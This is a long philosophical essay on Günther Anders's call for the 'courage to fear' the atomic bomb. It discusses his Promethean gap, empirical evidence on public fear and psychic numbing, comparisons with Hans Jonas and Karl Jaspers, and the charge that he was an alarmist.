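# Günther Anders on the courage to fear

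## Why Anders thought people were unable to fear the bomb

Günther Anders (1902–1992) was a German-Jewish philosopher and a campaigner against nuclear weapons. He argued that modern people make things whose effects they can neither picture nor feel, and that the atomic bomb is the extreme case. He concluded that people living under the threat of the bomb were not afraid enough, and that each had a duty to become more afraid and to frighten others. He called for the courage to fear (*Mut zur Angst*), by which he meant the willingness to feel a fear that matches the danger, even if one would rather not and others laugh.

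Anders grew up as Günther Stern in Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland, and studied under the philosophers Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger. His first wife was Hannah Arendt, who later became a famous political theorist. He fled from the Nazis to Paris in 1933 and moved to the United States in 1936. He got by there on odd jobs, on an assembly line and in Hollywood film studios (Anna Pollmann, *The Second Death*, 2024). He settled in Vienna in 1950.

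Anders heard the news of Hiroshima on the radio on 6 August 1945, and for years he could not write about it. In a 1982 introduction, partly reproduced on the website Aphelis, he recalls making a first attempt in 1952 or 1953, when he wrote little more than an admission that he could not imagine what "we" had made. A few days later he concluded that this inability was itself the danger, and that Hiroshima could happen again because people can produce more than they can imagine.

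Anders makes this argument in three texts. The longest is an essay on the bomb in his main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), which came out in English as *The Obsolescence of the Human* in December 2025. "Commandments in the Atomic Age" appeared in the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in July 1957 and tells readers what to think when they wake up. "Theses for the Atomic Age" came out of a two-day seminar at the Free University of Berlin in February 1959. According to the editorial note in the Spanish edition, *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (2019), the students asked Anders for something to discuss, and he left them the theses. He published them in 1960, and an English translation by his wife, Charlotte Zelka, followed in 1962.

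### The Promethean gap

Anders's central idea is the Promethean gap (*prometheisches Gefälle*), the distance between what humans can make and do and what they can imagine, feel and answer for. The name refers to Prometheus, the Titan of Greek myth who gave humans fire. Anders thought human faculties have different limits. He roughly estimated that we can kill thousands of people, imagine perhaps ten dead, and mourn or repent one at most.

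People can plan and carry out the destruction of a city because it is a technical job. When they try to picture the result, they get only a vague image of smoke, blood and rubble, and they manage to feel far less than they can picture. Anders says this limit on feeling applies to every emotion, to fear as much as to mourning and repentance.

This inability is dangerous because feeling and imagination also restrain people. A man who is about to kill someone in front of him can see what he is doing, and the sight may stop him. A man who uses a bomb can't see what he is doing, and the harm is too great for him to feel, so he loses that restraint. Anders states the rule in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*: "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance."

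Anders gives the example of a bomber pilot whom an interviewer asked, after his return, what he had been thinking about during the flight. The pilot answered that he could not get the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator out of his head. Anders does not care whether this was cynicism or naivety. He is struck by the absence of inner conflict. In the older conflicts that philosophers wrote about, such as duty against inclination, the two sides fought inside one person. In the pilot there is no fight, because the man who drops the bomb and the man who worries about his debts no longer have any contact with each other. Anders thinks of the employees of the Nazi death camps who went home to be good fathers. A single anecdote proves little, but this one illustrates what he means by a gap.

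Anders denies that the gap between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel is just the old difference between abstract thinking, which covers a great deal, and perception, which takes in only what is near, because destroying a city is not an act of abstraction and imagining its destruction is not an act of perception. He concedes that the gap is not a defect in itself. It may well be biologically useful for our faculties to have different ranges, since they have different functions. It becomes a problem when the differences grow so large that the faculties can no longer deal with the same object. Anders thinks the differences do grow, because making and thinking expand more or less at will, while imagination stretches only a little and feeling hardly at all.

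Anders also argues that people know roughly what a nuclear war would do without grasping it. He suspects that they say "I know, I know" to avoid having to know any more. In his view, the president grasps it no better than the miner does. In the 1962 English version of his theses, which The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes at length, Anders calls people "inverted Utopians" because they cannot imagine what they produce, whereas ordinary utopians cannot produce what they imagine.

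### Too large to notice

Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal when it is too small to set off a reaction. Anders thought they had overlooked stimuli that are too large to set off one, which he called supraliminal (*überschwellig*). He first applied the word to history. An afternoon nap he had taken three years earlier was too small an event for any historian to record, and a nuclear war would be too large, because no history would remain for it to be part of. In the theses, he argued that the mind has a similar limit. The death of one person can still move us, but the deaths of a hundred thousand are more than we can imagine, so they trigger neither horror nor restraint.

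Anders uses the term "apocalypse-blindness" for the inability to take in that humanity could end, even when one knows the facts. A well-informed person may read in the newspaper that Einstein warned of general annihilation and not react, just as people usually don't react to what they read in newspapers. Anders insists that this calm is a lack of imagination and should not be mistaken for courage.

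Dries and Walker (2023) point out in *Endzeitstimmungsbild* that Anders later compared the misery of the nuclear age with that of the nineteenth-century factory worker. The worker felt his misery in his own body, but hardly anyone feels the misery of the nuclear age as misery, although it concerns everybody. They also note that Anders came to speak of "apocalypse-laziness" and "apocalypse-indifference" as well as blindness. These terms allow for more ordinary causes, such as habit and politicians who play down the danger. Adding them seems sensible, because a person who has stopped noticing a threat is in a different state from one who never could notice it.

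### Illiterates of fear

After describing the frightening situation, Anders turns to the people in danger and asks where our fear is. He could not find any, not even the moderate amount one would expect in a flu epidemic. He takes up the objection that the 1950s were famous for fear, since people called the period the "age of anxiety", after a long poem by W. H. Auden from 1947.

Anders accepts the phrase as a name for the years of dictatorship, camps and burning cities, but he objects to what happened to it afterwards. The Danish philosopher Kierkegaard had made fear a technical term a hundred years earlier, Heidegger had adopted it, and now the word appeared in every literary magazine and in advertisements for sleeping pills. Fear had become a commodity, and very few of the people who talked about it spoke because they were afraid. At best, he had met some who were frightened by how little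 fear they could feel, and a few who were ashamed of having put the newspaper down and gone back to the worries of the next day. He concludes that we are "illiterates of fear" when measured by the fear that would be fitting. In the *Commandments* Anders adds that the slogan does harm, since people who believe they are already too anxious will not try to become more so.

Anders thought this was partly because the bomb appeared at a bad time to ask people to fear something new. In August 1945, millions of them were just daring to go to bed without fear of the police or an air raid.

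Anders also finds a deeper historical cause in the belief in progress. In earlier centuries, a small omen was enough to cause mass terror about the end of the world. Now the end was technically possible and mass media could have spread the alarm in a day, yet everything was quiet apart from some agitation among scientists. He thinks that generations of faith in automatic progress had left people unable to conceive of an end. If history always gets better, then whatever is bad is merely not yet better and will soon be past. To someone who believes this, a "bad end" is impossible because nothing is really bad and history never ends.

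He thinks this attitude survives in people who no longer believe in progress, since attitudes change more slowly than opinions. He sees it in the American funeral business, with its corpses in makeup and its cemeteries advertised like holiday resorts, and in the Darwinist idea that the death of whole species serves the ascent of life. He also sees it in how short people's idea of the future has become. In his view, people in 1956 counted 1967 as the future, but the year 2500 was too vague to them for them to think of the people living then as their great-grandchildren.

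The two explanations are somewhat less compatible than Anders suggests. He calls the Promethean gap the main root and treats it as part of human nature. Yet he also writes that the expectation of judgement and hell once taught people fear, and that this fear exceeded anything his contemporaries felt under terror regimes or carpet bombing. If so, people have at least once been able to fear something as large as an apocalypse, and the limits of feeling cannot be as fixed as the scale of one, ten and thousands implies. This supports his later demand that people train their moral imagination, which makes sense only if those limits can change. But it also means that history, rather than human nature, has to explain much of the inability to fear the bomb.

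Dawsey (2026) raises a related question from the left in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, asking what becomes of the conflict between workers and capitalists if the problem is a failure of comprehension common to all humans. Anders was at least aware that this view could obscure who was to blame. In the bomb essay, he warns against talk of the "suicide of mankind" because it gives an alibi to the few who control the weapons.

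### How much fear was there?

Anders claimed that he could find no fear, and also that whatever fear existed fell short of the danger. Polls provide some evidence about the first claim. They are of little use for the second, because a war that might end humanity would justify almost any amount of fear.

The best survey evidence for Anders's view comes from *Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties*, a 1955 book by the American sociologist Samuel Stouffer. In the summer of 1954, interviewers asked nearly 5,000 Americans what kinds of things they worried about most. Eighty percent named only personal and family matters. About 8 percent of the answers mentioned world problems of any kind, including war. The subject was well known by then, since an American hydrogen bomb test had showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash a few months earlier. But an open question measures what is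 on people's minds, and someone who answers "money" may still be frightened of the bomb when it comes up. By 1957, Gallup found that about half of Americans considered fallout a real danger.

Paul Boyer's *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) traces a wave of fear in the United States directly after Hiroshima, which atomic scientists deliberately encouraged and which had largely ebbed by 1950. Pollmann's *Apokalypse für Anfänger* (2018) largely supports Anders on West Germany, where people were busy with reconstruction and at first did not take in what Hiroshima meant. By contrast, Frank Biess's *German Angst* (2020) argues that fear ran through West German public life from 1945 on, while the manners of the 1950s favoured emotional restraint. If Biess is right, Anders could have missed much of this fear by looking for visible terror.

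Japan is the clearest counterexample. By August 1955, before the bomb essay, more than 30 million Japanese, about a third of the population, had signed petitions against nuclear weapons after the fishing boat incident. Anders mentions the boat and the crew member who died, but the cities he names when looking for fear are Vienna, Paris, London and New York.

When Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government planned to equip the West German army with nuclear weapons under American control, a campaign called "Fight the Nuclear Death" brought one and a half million citizens out to protest over several months, by Pollmann's count. Anders had already argued in 1956 that mass actions against the bomb confirm that the danger is acute but do not show that millions are waiting in terror for the end. The German case supports his view to some extent. Pollmann points out that many protesters also feared for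 German reunification, and voters had given Adenauer an absolute majority in September 1957, when his nuclear plans were already public.

Anders's description fits the western cities of about 1955 fairly well, but less well with every year after that. He repeated it more or less unchanged in February 1959, to students whose committee had grown out of the nuclear protests. *Anti-Communism* (1962), an essay in the American magazine *Partisan Review*, gives nearly the opposite diagnosis. It says that "sheer animal fear of a catastrophe" had become a political factor of primary importance, and that intellectuals no longer felt ashamed to admit it.

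### Do feelings keep up with the numbers?

The other half of Anders's diagnosis is psychological, and it came before a similar idea from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. In 1962 Lifton interviewed 75 survivors in Hiroshima. Many told him that within minutes of the explosion they had stopped feeling anything, although they clearly saw what was going on around them. In *Death in Life* (1968) he called this "psychic numbing", and he later extended the idea to the public in nuclear states. Psychic numbing resembles apocalypse-blindness, but Lifton's survivors shut down to protect themselves from a feeling that would have overwhelmed them, while Anders thought his contemporaries never had the feeling at all.

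In a 1997 study led by David Fetherstonhaugh, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked participants how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk from the disease and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk, so participants gave each life saved less weight when more people were at risk. Elizabeth Dunn and Claire Ashton-James measured feeling more directly in *On Emotional Innumeracy* (2008). People who predicted how they would react to a disaster expected to be sadder if more had died, but those who read the news of it reported about the same sadness whatever the death toll.

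Another set of experiments seems to support the bottom of Anders's scale, where feeling extends to only one person. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic paid participants five dollars to fill in a survey, then let them donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about a single girl from Mali, Rokia, gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. In a series of studies from 2014, Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and others found that sympathy began to fall as soon as a second child was added.

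These last results have not held up well. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the Rokia study with about 1,000 people and published the outcome in 2023. They found no advantage for the single victim, and their reanalysis of the older literature suggested publication bias. The donations in their version were hypothetical, so defenders of the effect can still question the result. Participants gave about as much for one victim as for many. This matters for Anders because his argument depends on feeling staying flat as the number of victims rises, and it doesn't require a single victim to move people more.

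A harder problem is that all these experiments are about compassion for strangers, whereas Anders wants to explain missing fear. He moves from one to the other in half a sentence, arguing that what holds for mourning must hold for the emotions in general. But a nuclear war would also kill the person trying to imagine it. Anders himself says that we can fear our own death, and that fear doesn't require imagining a large number of deaths. Someone who took in only that he and his children might burn could still be terrified. If he is calm anyway, the size of the death toll cannot be the whole reason. More likely, he does not believe the war will happen, has got used to the idea, or thinks there is nothing he could do.

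## What kind of fear Anders demanded, and why he called it knowledge

In the *Commandments* of 1957, Anders tells his readers to overcome their calm. They should "have the courage to be afraid" and force themselves to produce as much fear as the danger calls for. He introduces this with "don't be a coward", and by a coward he means someone who shrinks from the fear itself, though the word usually means someone who fears too much. Courage also includes fear in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, where the brave man fears the right things in the right way, and a man who feared nothing, not even earthquakes, would be mad or numb.

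Thesis 13, written two years later, extends the duty to other people. The Brooklyn Rail quotes the English version: "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself." The play on the biblical commandment has a serious point, because a few theses earlier Anders argues that radioactive clouds cross borders and have made everyone on Earth a neighbour. He also calls the unborn our "neighbours in time".

### Fearless, stirring and loving

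In thesis 13, Anders lists three marks of the fear he wanted. It is fearless, because it excludes any fear of people who would mock us as cowards. It is stirring, because it drives us into the streets rather than under the bed. And it is loving, because we fear for everyone, including later generations, and not only for ourselves.

These marks rule out panic, in which people freeze or try to save themselves. The last one also rules out fear for one's own side alone, though Anders does not mention this. Fear helped motivate the building of the bomb. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), Anders gives the need to forestall Hitler as a main reason why the work went ahead so eagerly during the war. That fear was reasonable and stirred people to act, but it did not extend to the inhabitants of enemy cities. A fear for everyone has to include them. Without this condition, an arms minister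 could appeal to the courage to fear as easily as a protester could.

In a footnote to thesis 13, Anders reverses a phrase of President Roosevelt's, who had named "freedom from fear" as one of four essential freedoms in January 1941. Anders says that we are fighting for the freedom *to* fear. This is a little unfair to Roosevelt, who meant worldwide disarmament, to the point where no country could attack another. But Anders's grievance, as he explains in the *Commandments*, was that politicians and generals treat the bomb as their own department and imply that other people do not even have the right to be afraid of it. He says people come to accept this by reasoning that they are not allowed to meddle, so they don't have to, and soon that they don't need to, because someone else is dealing with the fear for them.

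Readers can easily confuse Anders's *Angst* with the anxiety that Kierkegaard and Heidegger wrote about. Both philosophers distinguished that anxiety, which has no definite object, from ordinary fear (*Furcht*) of something a person can name, as Schweppenhäuser explains in *›Mut zur Angst‹ oder ›angstfreies Leben‹?* (2016). Kierkegaard's Adam feels anxiety when God forbids him the fruit and he senses that he is free to do something, though he doesn't yet know what. For Heidegger, anxiety comes from facing one's own death and frees a person to live a life of his own. Heidegger also used the phrase *Mut zur Angst*, and Anders, his former student, probably knew that he was echoing it.

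By their definitions, however, the fear Anders demands is ordinary fear, because it has an object. He too speaks of fearing "nothingness", but he means a world with no people left in it. He was irritated by commentators who called Heidegger's "being toward the end" a prophecy of the nuclear age. Heidegger had been thinking of the lone individual, such as a soldier at the front, whose death is certain. Nobody has shown that humanity's death is certain too, and Anders objects that talking as if it were turns the catastrophe into a chance for humanity to become "authentic". He wanted people to fear the end so that they would prevent it.

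### The argument

Anders never set out his reasoning step by step, but the bomb essay, the commandments and the theses together contain an argument like this:

1. Humanity can now end itself, and it will always be able to.
2. Someone who knows this but feels nothing has not grasped it.
3. To fear the end of humanity is to imagine it concretely.
4. People hold back only from what they have grasped.
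5. People may be able to stretch their capacity to feel by practice.

So each person must try to become more afraid, and must help others to do the same.

Anders argues convincingly that the nuclear threat is permanent. Even if governments destroyed every bomb, he writes in the *Commandments*, people would still know how to build one, and the blueprints are as indestructible as Plato's ideas. The goal therefore has to be never to use the bomb, rather than to stop having it, and people have to achieve this again every day. His assumption that a nuclear war would kill everyone is weaker, since many specialists now expect that some people would survive even a very large one. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the chance that nuclear war will destroy humanity or its long-term potential in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000.

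The claim about restraint is too strong. Laws, habits and locks restrain many people who don't grasp the danger. The United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with coded locks in the 1960s, and these work whether or not a pilot understands what his weapon would do. Still, somebody had to take the danger seriously enough to install the locks, and that could be enough for Anders's argument.

### Can fear reveal a danger?

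Anders calls fear a kind of knowledge because he thinks the senses are no use in grasping the danger. In thesis 12, he calls perception a "false witness" because our eyes show us only what is near, while our actions now reach everywhere. Only imagination can reach as far. He says people who want to escape from reality now hide in what they can see around them rather than in fantasy. He returned to this idea after the reactor accident of 1986 in *Ten theses on Chernobyl*, where he locates the danger in its invisibility and asks people to understand the invisible as if it were right in front of them.

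Anders writes in thesis 8 that imagining that someone we love no longer exists is hard, but child's play compared with imagining that the whole human world is gone, including anyone who could miss it. In thesis 13, he adds that fear *is* this act of imagination in concrete form. A person who isn't afraid has therefore not really imagined the end of the human world, whatever he may know about it.

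Plausibly, people can know something without grasping it. Tolstoy's Ivan Ilyich learned at school that Caius is a man, that men are mortal and that Caius is therefore mortal. When he is dying, he finds that this had never seemed to apply to him. He has not learned a new general fact about men. But philosophers disagree about whether an emotion can supply the missing grasp.

Christine Tappolet argues in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016) that emotions resemble perceptions. Fear presents a thing as dangerous, much as sight presents it as red. Her view explains how people can fear flying while believing it is safe, just as a stick in water looks bent to people who know it is straight. Apocalypse-blindness would then be the reverse case, in which people believe a thing is dangerous but it does not appear dangerous to them. Against this, Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni point out in *The Emotions*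 (2012) that fear always rests on some other mental state. I have to see, remember or imagine a dog's teeth before I can be afraid of them. Jean Moritz Müller goes further in *The World-Directedness of Emotional Feeling* (2019) and argues that fear responds to a danger we are already aware of, in which case fear cannot be what reveals it.

Anders's own examples favour the critics. His newspaper reader already believes Einstein's warning, and physicists found out what the bomb does by methods that did not depend on being frightened. The case of flying also shows that being afraid of something is poor evidence that it is dangerous. But fear may still lead to understanding without being a source of facts. In *Emotional Insight* (2013), Michael Brady argues that emotions keep our attention on their objects and make us look for reasons. A person who is afraid of nuclear war is more likely to ask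 how many warheads there are and who can order their launch. This is less than Anders claimed for fear, but it is enough to make fear worth having.

The idea that fear and concrete imagining are the same thing is harder to defend. The American strategist Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) contains a table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states", which runs from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a hundred years. Kahn had thought about the aftermath in more detail than almost anyone, and wrote about it quite calmly. Anders could reply that Kahn calculated the aftermath without imagining it. But if a thought must frighten to count as imagining, the idea is true by definition and we learn nothing about Kahn from it. A more sensible claim is that a vivid picture of a nuclear war will usually frighten people who think it could happen and who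 care about those who would die.

An older tradition regards fear as an obstacle to knowledge. Schweppenhäuser traces it from Epicurus to the political scientist Franz Neumann, who warned in the 1950s that fear can make free decisions impossible. On this view, understanding the causes of things dispels fear, and fear inhibits thinking. The first claim holds for fears that rest on a mistake, such as the fear of angry gods, but learning how a hydrogen bomb works does not make anyone safer. The second claim is a real problem for Anders, because demanding a fear that leaves people clear-headed enough to act does not show that they can feel it.

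Even if fear of nuclear war is fitting, meaning that its strength matches the danger, it does not follow that anyone has a duty to feel it. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson insist on this distinction in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000). They point out that a cruel joke may be funny even if it would be wrong to laugh. Nor is anyone obliged to feel every fitting emotion, since nobody would have the time. Anders needs a further reason why this fear is a duty, and his only good one is that it may stop people from using the bomb. I would therefore put less weight than he did on the claim that fear is knowledge, and more on the claim that it restrains people.

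### How much fear is fitting?

Anders's rule is that fear should correspond to the magnitude of the danger. This could mean the size of the harm alone or the size of the harm together with its likelihood, and the two readings can rank dangers differently. Suppose, to use an example that is not from Anders, that one danger has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 100,000 people and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing all 8 billion. If only the harm counts, the second deserves 80,000 times as much fear. If likelihood counts too, the first is slightly worse, with 10,000 expected deaths against 8,000.

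Ignoring likelihood completely would be strange, because we would then have to fear the remotest chance of extinction as much as a missile already in flight. Anders could answer that the 8,000 leaves out most of the loss. He holds that the end of humanity would also take away everyone who might have lived later, and even the dead, since nobody would remember them. That is a good reason to rank the second danger above the first. But it makes the loss so large that almost any probability of it would outweigh every ordinary danger, and a rule with that result gives little guidance.

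His better reply is that the danger is permanent. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the risk over the century would be about 63%. This calculation is again an illustration, not his own, but it shows how a risk that looks small in any given year can deserve a great deal of fear. That fear could also be useful if it led people to reduce the risk, since at 0.1% a year the risk over a century would be only about 10%. However, these figures are for a war, and the chance that humanity ends is smaller if a war would leave survivors.

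A further difficulty is that Anders wants people to think of the bomb every morning, when a risk of 1% a year is about 1 in 36,000 on any given day. Most people instead treat the bomb like the possibility of being run over by a car, in a comparison from Liberties' *Against Nuclear Stoicism, or the Wisdom of Fear*, and for a single day that isn't foolish. People ought to fear the combined risk of many days, but it is hard to see how anyone could feel that total. A steady concern that moves people to act year after year seems to fit the danger better than daily terror.

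### Can anyone fear on purpose?

In the bomb essay, Anders concedes that people may be unable to enlarge their capacity to feel, and that the situation would then be hopeless. But he thinks a moralist may not simply accept this, because the belief may come from laziness or an untested theory of feeling. He thinks only an experiment can settle the question, so he asks people to attempt "moral stretching exercises" (*moralische Streckübungen*), which strain their usual powers of imagination and feeling. The exercises are meant to train what he calls moral imagination (*moralische Phantasie*), the capacity to picture and feel the effects of one's actions.

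Anders says almost nothing about how to do the exercises, and he thinks it impossible to give concrete instructions. He describes only the moment before they begin, when a person recites to himself what he has so far failed to imagine and feel, as if calling to faculties left behind on the other side of a gap. Anders says that what happens next cannot be put into words. He admits that this sounds like mysticism, but points out that mystics seek something beyond the human world, while he wants people to take in a thing they have made themselves. He also admits that the demand is violent and that it resembles the "human engineering" he attacks earlier in the book, which adapts people to their machines. He defends it by saying that he wants to expand what people can imagine and feel in order to bring the machines back under control.

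Anders argues in the essay's appendix that such stretching is not new. People already make room for something too large when they brace themselves for bad news. More generally, he argues that human beings have no fixed nature and have always had to shape their feelings to fit the societies they built. He says that every new religion founded a new system of feeling, and that the Nazis manufactured feelings on a colossal scale so that their victims would accept the terror more easily.

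His main example is a symphony by Bruckner. While we listen, the music fills us and gives the soul a breadth that it could not have given itself. Yet a human being composed the symphony, so we can regard it as a device people have made to extend their own capacity to feel. Anders adds that works of art create feelings that nobody could have had without them, as well as expressing existing ones.

The appendix makes a good case that feelings change over time. Bernd Bösel, writing in the journal issue that Dries introduces in *Günther Anders aktuell* (2018), notes that Anders still complained in 1986 that nobody had written a history of feelings. This was no longer quite true, since Jean Delumeau had published a long history of fear in the West in 1978. Such histories support Anders on the main point, but they do not show that a person can change his feelings by deciding to. Religions and propaganda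 needed whole institutions to change feelings, and Bruckner's listener has an orchestra in front of him and goes back to his normal size when it stops.

Anders's word for the exercises, *Exerzitien*, suggests a more useful model. It is also the German name for the *Spiritual Exercises* of Ignatius of Loyola, the sixteenth-century founder of the Jesuits, who did give instructions. In his meditation on hell, one is to see the fires, hear the screams, smell the smoke, taste the tears and feel the heat, in turn. Kant recommended something similar for sympathy. He thought nobody can have a duty simply to feel, but we do have a duty not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because what we see there will awaken the feeling. In the same way, a person can't simply decide to be afraid of nuclear war, but he can read what survivors have written. Anders himself travelled to Hiroshima in 1958 and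 published a diary of the visit. If the duty to fear is a duty to do such things, people can carry it out.

The attempt may fail anyway, but in thesis 14 Anders argues that the failure is useful. He writes that repeated frustration does not refute the need to try again, and that each failure warns us against starting new actions whose effects exceed our capacity to fear. Someone who tries and fails to fear what a hydrogen bomb would do has at least learned not to trust his own calm. The argument is ingenious because it gives the exercise a point even if our capacity to feel turns out to be fixed.

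As a rule for action, though, it would also rule out some very good actions. The campaign that eradicated smallpox saved many millions of lives, and nobody can feel that number either. Our failure to feel such numbers shows at most that we have to judge large actions by something other than our feelings, which is awkward for Anders, who wanted feeling to catch up.

### Jonas's heuristics of fear

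Hans Jonas (1903–1993), who had also studied under Husserl and Heidegger, gave fear a similar role in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He called his method the "heuristics of fear" (*Heuristik der Furcht*) because it used fear as a means of finding something out. Jonas thought that we recognise what is bad more easily than what is good, and that we often learn what we value only when we imagine losing it. He therefore argued that to discover what new technologies put at risk, we should picture the worst they might do to human beings and notice what appals us.

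Two duties follow from this, and both could have come from Anders. People must form an idea of the distant effects of their technology, and they must then summon a feeling appropriate to those effects. Jonas saw that this feeling does not arise by itself, because the threat is to people not yet born rather than to us. He contrasted this fear with the one on which Thomas Hobbes had based politics, the fear of one's own violent death, which needs no encouragement. The fear Jonas had in mind is close to the loving fear of thesis 13.

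However, Anders and Jonas used fear for different purposes. Anders took it for granted that the end of humanity would be terrible and asked why nobody felt it. Jonas wanted fear to help find out what is worth protecting. He did not think fear could justify the answer, so he turned to metaphysics and argued that there is an obligation for humanity to exist. He was also more explicit than Anders about uncertainty. He held that when the stakes are this high, we must give the bad forecast priority over the good one, and that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole. A government can use these rules to decide what to do, which it can't do with "be more afraid", but they have the same problem with very small probabilities.

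The two men also disagreed about who should fear. Anders thought that nobody was competent to decide about the end of the world, and that everyone therefore had the same right and duty to raise the alarm. Jonas placed more hope in those who govern, and was willing to consider whether a well-informed autocracy might protect the future better than a democracy. Still, Jonas knew how much they had in common, and he apologised to Anders for coming so close to his arguments.

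## The charge of alarmism and Anders's answers

Anders told people to frighten their neighbours, so critics called him an alarmist. They also said that he was meddling in matters he did not understand and that fear of the bomb helped the Soviet Union. As the decades passed without a nuclear war, it became easy to say that he had been wrong.

### Panic

In 1979, the journalist Mathias Greffrath interviewed Anders for a book of conversations with social scientists who had fled the Nazis. Anders accepted the label *Panikmacher*, someone who spreads panic. "Yes, that is what we are trying to be," he said, and he called the word an *Ehrenwort*. *Ehrenwort* normally means a solemn promise, but Anders jokingly used it to mean a word that does a person honour. Bauer (2023) took the title *Panikmacher, ein Ehrenwort* from this line.

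In his theses on Chernobyl, Anders also says that he and his allies make a profession of sowing panic. He blames the complaint on people who still believe that a citizen's first duty is to keep calm, a maxim he attributes to the Austrian statesman Metternich. It actually comes from the governor of Berlin, who put it on placards in 1806 announcing that the king of Prussia had lost a battle.

Anders argues that the danger lies in the bomb and the reactor, and that people who see it in the panic have it backwards. This is true as far as it goes, but panic can also be dangerous. Wayne Leys, an American philosopher, made this point in a 1953 essay, excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *Human Values in the Atomic Age* (2013). Leys wrote that fear of the bomb "is not the beginning of wisdom", reversing what the Bible says about the fear of God. He had noticed that people used the same fear to justify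 both pacifism and McCarthyism, the hunt for communists in American public life. He thought good citizens needed the emotional balance of people who sleep well at night.

Later events gave Leys some support. Costello (2014), in *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True*, reports that the historian Paul Boyer concluded in 1986 that fear was the main legacy of the atomic scientists who had tried to frighten Americans after Hiroshima, and that this fear had fed anti-communist hysteria. In 2003 the American government argued for invading Iraq by appealing to fear of nuclear weapons that turned out not to exist.

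Anders could reply that McCarthy's followers did not have the loving fear he had asked for. But a speaker who frightens a crowd can't choose which kind of fear people feel. Anders also knew that panic could be harmful. In the seventh Chernobyl thesis, he accuses the nuclear industry of orchestrating a panic about oil running out. "Panic-maker" is therefore a title of honour only for people who are right about the danger, and accepting it does not show that Anders was right.

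### Who is competent to judge?

In early April 1957, Chancellor Adenauer described tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, as little more than a development of artillery. A week later, eighteen leading West German nuclear scientists answered him in the Göttingen Manifesto. They included the Nobel laureates Otto Hahn, Max Born, Werner Heisenberg and Max von Laue. They explained that each tactical weapon had roughly the effect of the Hiroshima bomb, and that the radioactivity from hydrogen bombs could probably already wipe out the population of West Germany. They said that none of them would help make, test or use nuclear weapons. Adenauer replied that they lacked the knowledge to judge the matter and, in Anders's account, told them not to meddle.

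In thesis 17, Anders argues that anyone who treats the end of humanity as a specialist field has already shown moral incompetence. He did not rely on the easy reply that the physicists knew more about the bomb than the chancellor did, because it would still have left the decision with experts. High office, he says, gives nobody the right to decide whether humanity continues to exist. In his view, citizens of a democracy have a right and a duty to take part in matters outside their own professions, and since the state belongs to them, this is hardly meddling. Anders's friend Robert Jungk agreed, writing that leaving such decisions to a few people makes a mockery of democracy. His remark appears in the foreword to *Burning Conscience* (1962), the letters between Anders and Claude Eatherly, who had flown the weather plane over Hiroshima.

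If nobody is competent, though, neither is Anders. Pollmann notes that Anders saw himself as the philosophical mentor of the protests, and in a letter to Arendt he joked about his reputation as a specialist in nuclear morality. Costello points out that Anders worked hard to recruit famous scientists as correspondents because the public listened to them.

This does not refute him, because warning is different from deciding. Anyone is qualified to object to being killed, and a philosopher's objection counts as much as a physicist's. Thesis 17 therefore gives Anders a say in what should be done about reactors, but it doesn't show that he is right about how dangerous they are, which is a question where expertise does matter. In his fourth Chernobyl thesis, Anders says that nuclear power stations threaten all life on Earth and that building and running them is worse than the military use of atomic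 energy. Specialists can check this. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and the governments concerned estimated that radiation from Chernobyl might eventually kill about 4,000 of the most exposed people. Other estimates run to tens of thousands, which is still far from the end of life on Earth.

The physicists were more careful about this distinction. They spoke confidently about the weapons but declared that they had no competence to propose policies for the great powers. Still, they did not leave the decision to Adenauer either, and recommended that West Germany renounce nuclear weapons.

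### Jaspers and the Soviet threat

Karl Jaspers (1883–1969) was one of the best-known German philosophers of the time and had supervised Arendt's doctorate. He gave a radio lecture on the bomb in 1956 and expanded it into a long book in 1958. He warned that nuclear war could destroy all human life and that totalitarian rule could destroy any life worth living. He believed that the Western threat of nuclear retaliation was holding Soviet power back, and that if the West alone gave up its bombs, it would risk losing its freedom without making peace secure. People had always been able to risk their lives for freedom, and he was willing to say that humanity as a whole might one day have to do so.

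Jaspers thought that the threat could keep the peace only for a time, and that people had to use that time to change how they thought and how states dealt with one another. In the lecture, as Grelz (2025) quotes him in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, he said it was brave to let oneself be "shaken to the core", which is quite close to the courage to fear.

Anders disliked both works. He told Arendt that the lecture had no urgency and that the book read as if Jaspers had dictated it. Arendt thought highly of the book, and he wrote to her that the two of them seemed to be standing on opposite shores. Grelz observes that he never fully explained his hostility, but thesis 5 gives some of his reasons. It names Jaspers together with Franz Josef Strauss, the West German defence minister, and makes four objections to the claim that only the threat of annihilation keeps totalitarianism in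 check:

- The Americans used the bomb in 1945, when they were in no danger of falling under totalitarian rule.
- The argument dates from the years when only one side had the bomb, and it has since become suicidal.
- Totalitarian regimes change, while a nuclear war would rule out any further change.
- The threat is itself totalitarian, because it blackmails everyone and turns the Earth into a camp with no way out.

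The first objection shows that governments may use the bomb without needing it, but not that the threat fails to restrain anyone. The second is right that carrying out the threat would be suicidal once both sides had bombs, but many strategists thought this was why neither would attack. The fourth is mostly rhetoric, since people in West Germany lived under the same threat as people in East Germany and could still march against it.

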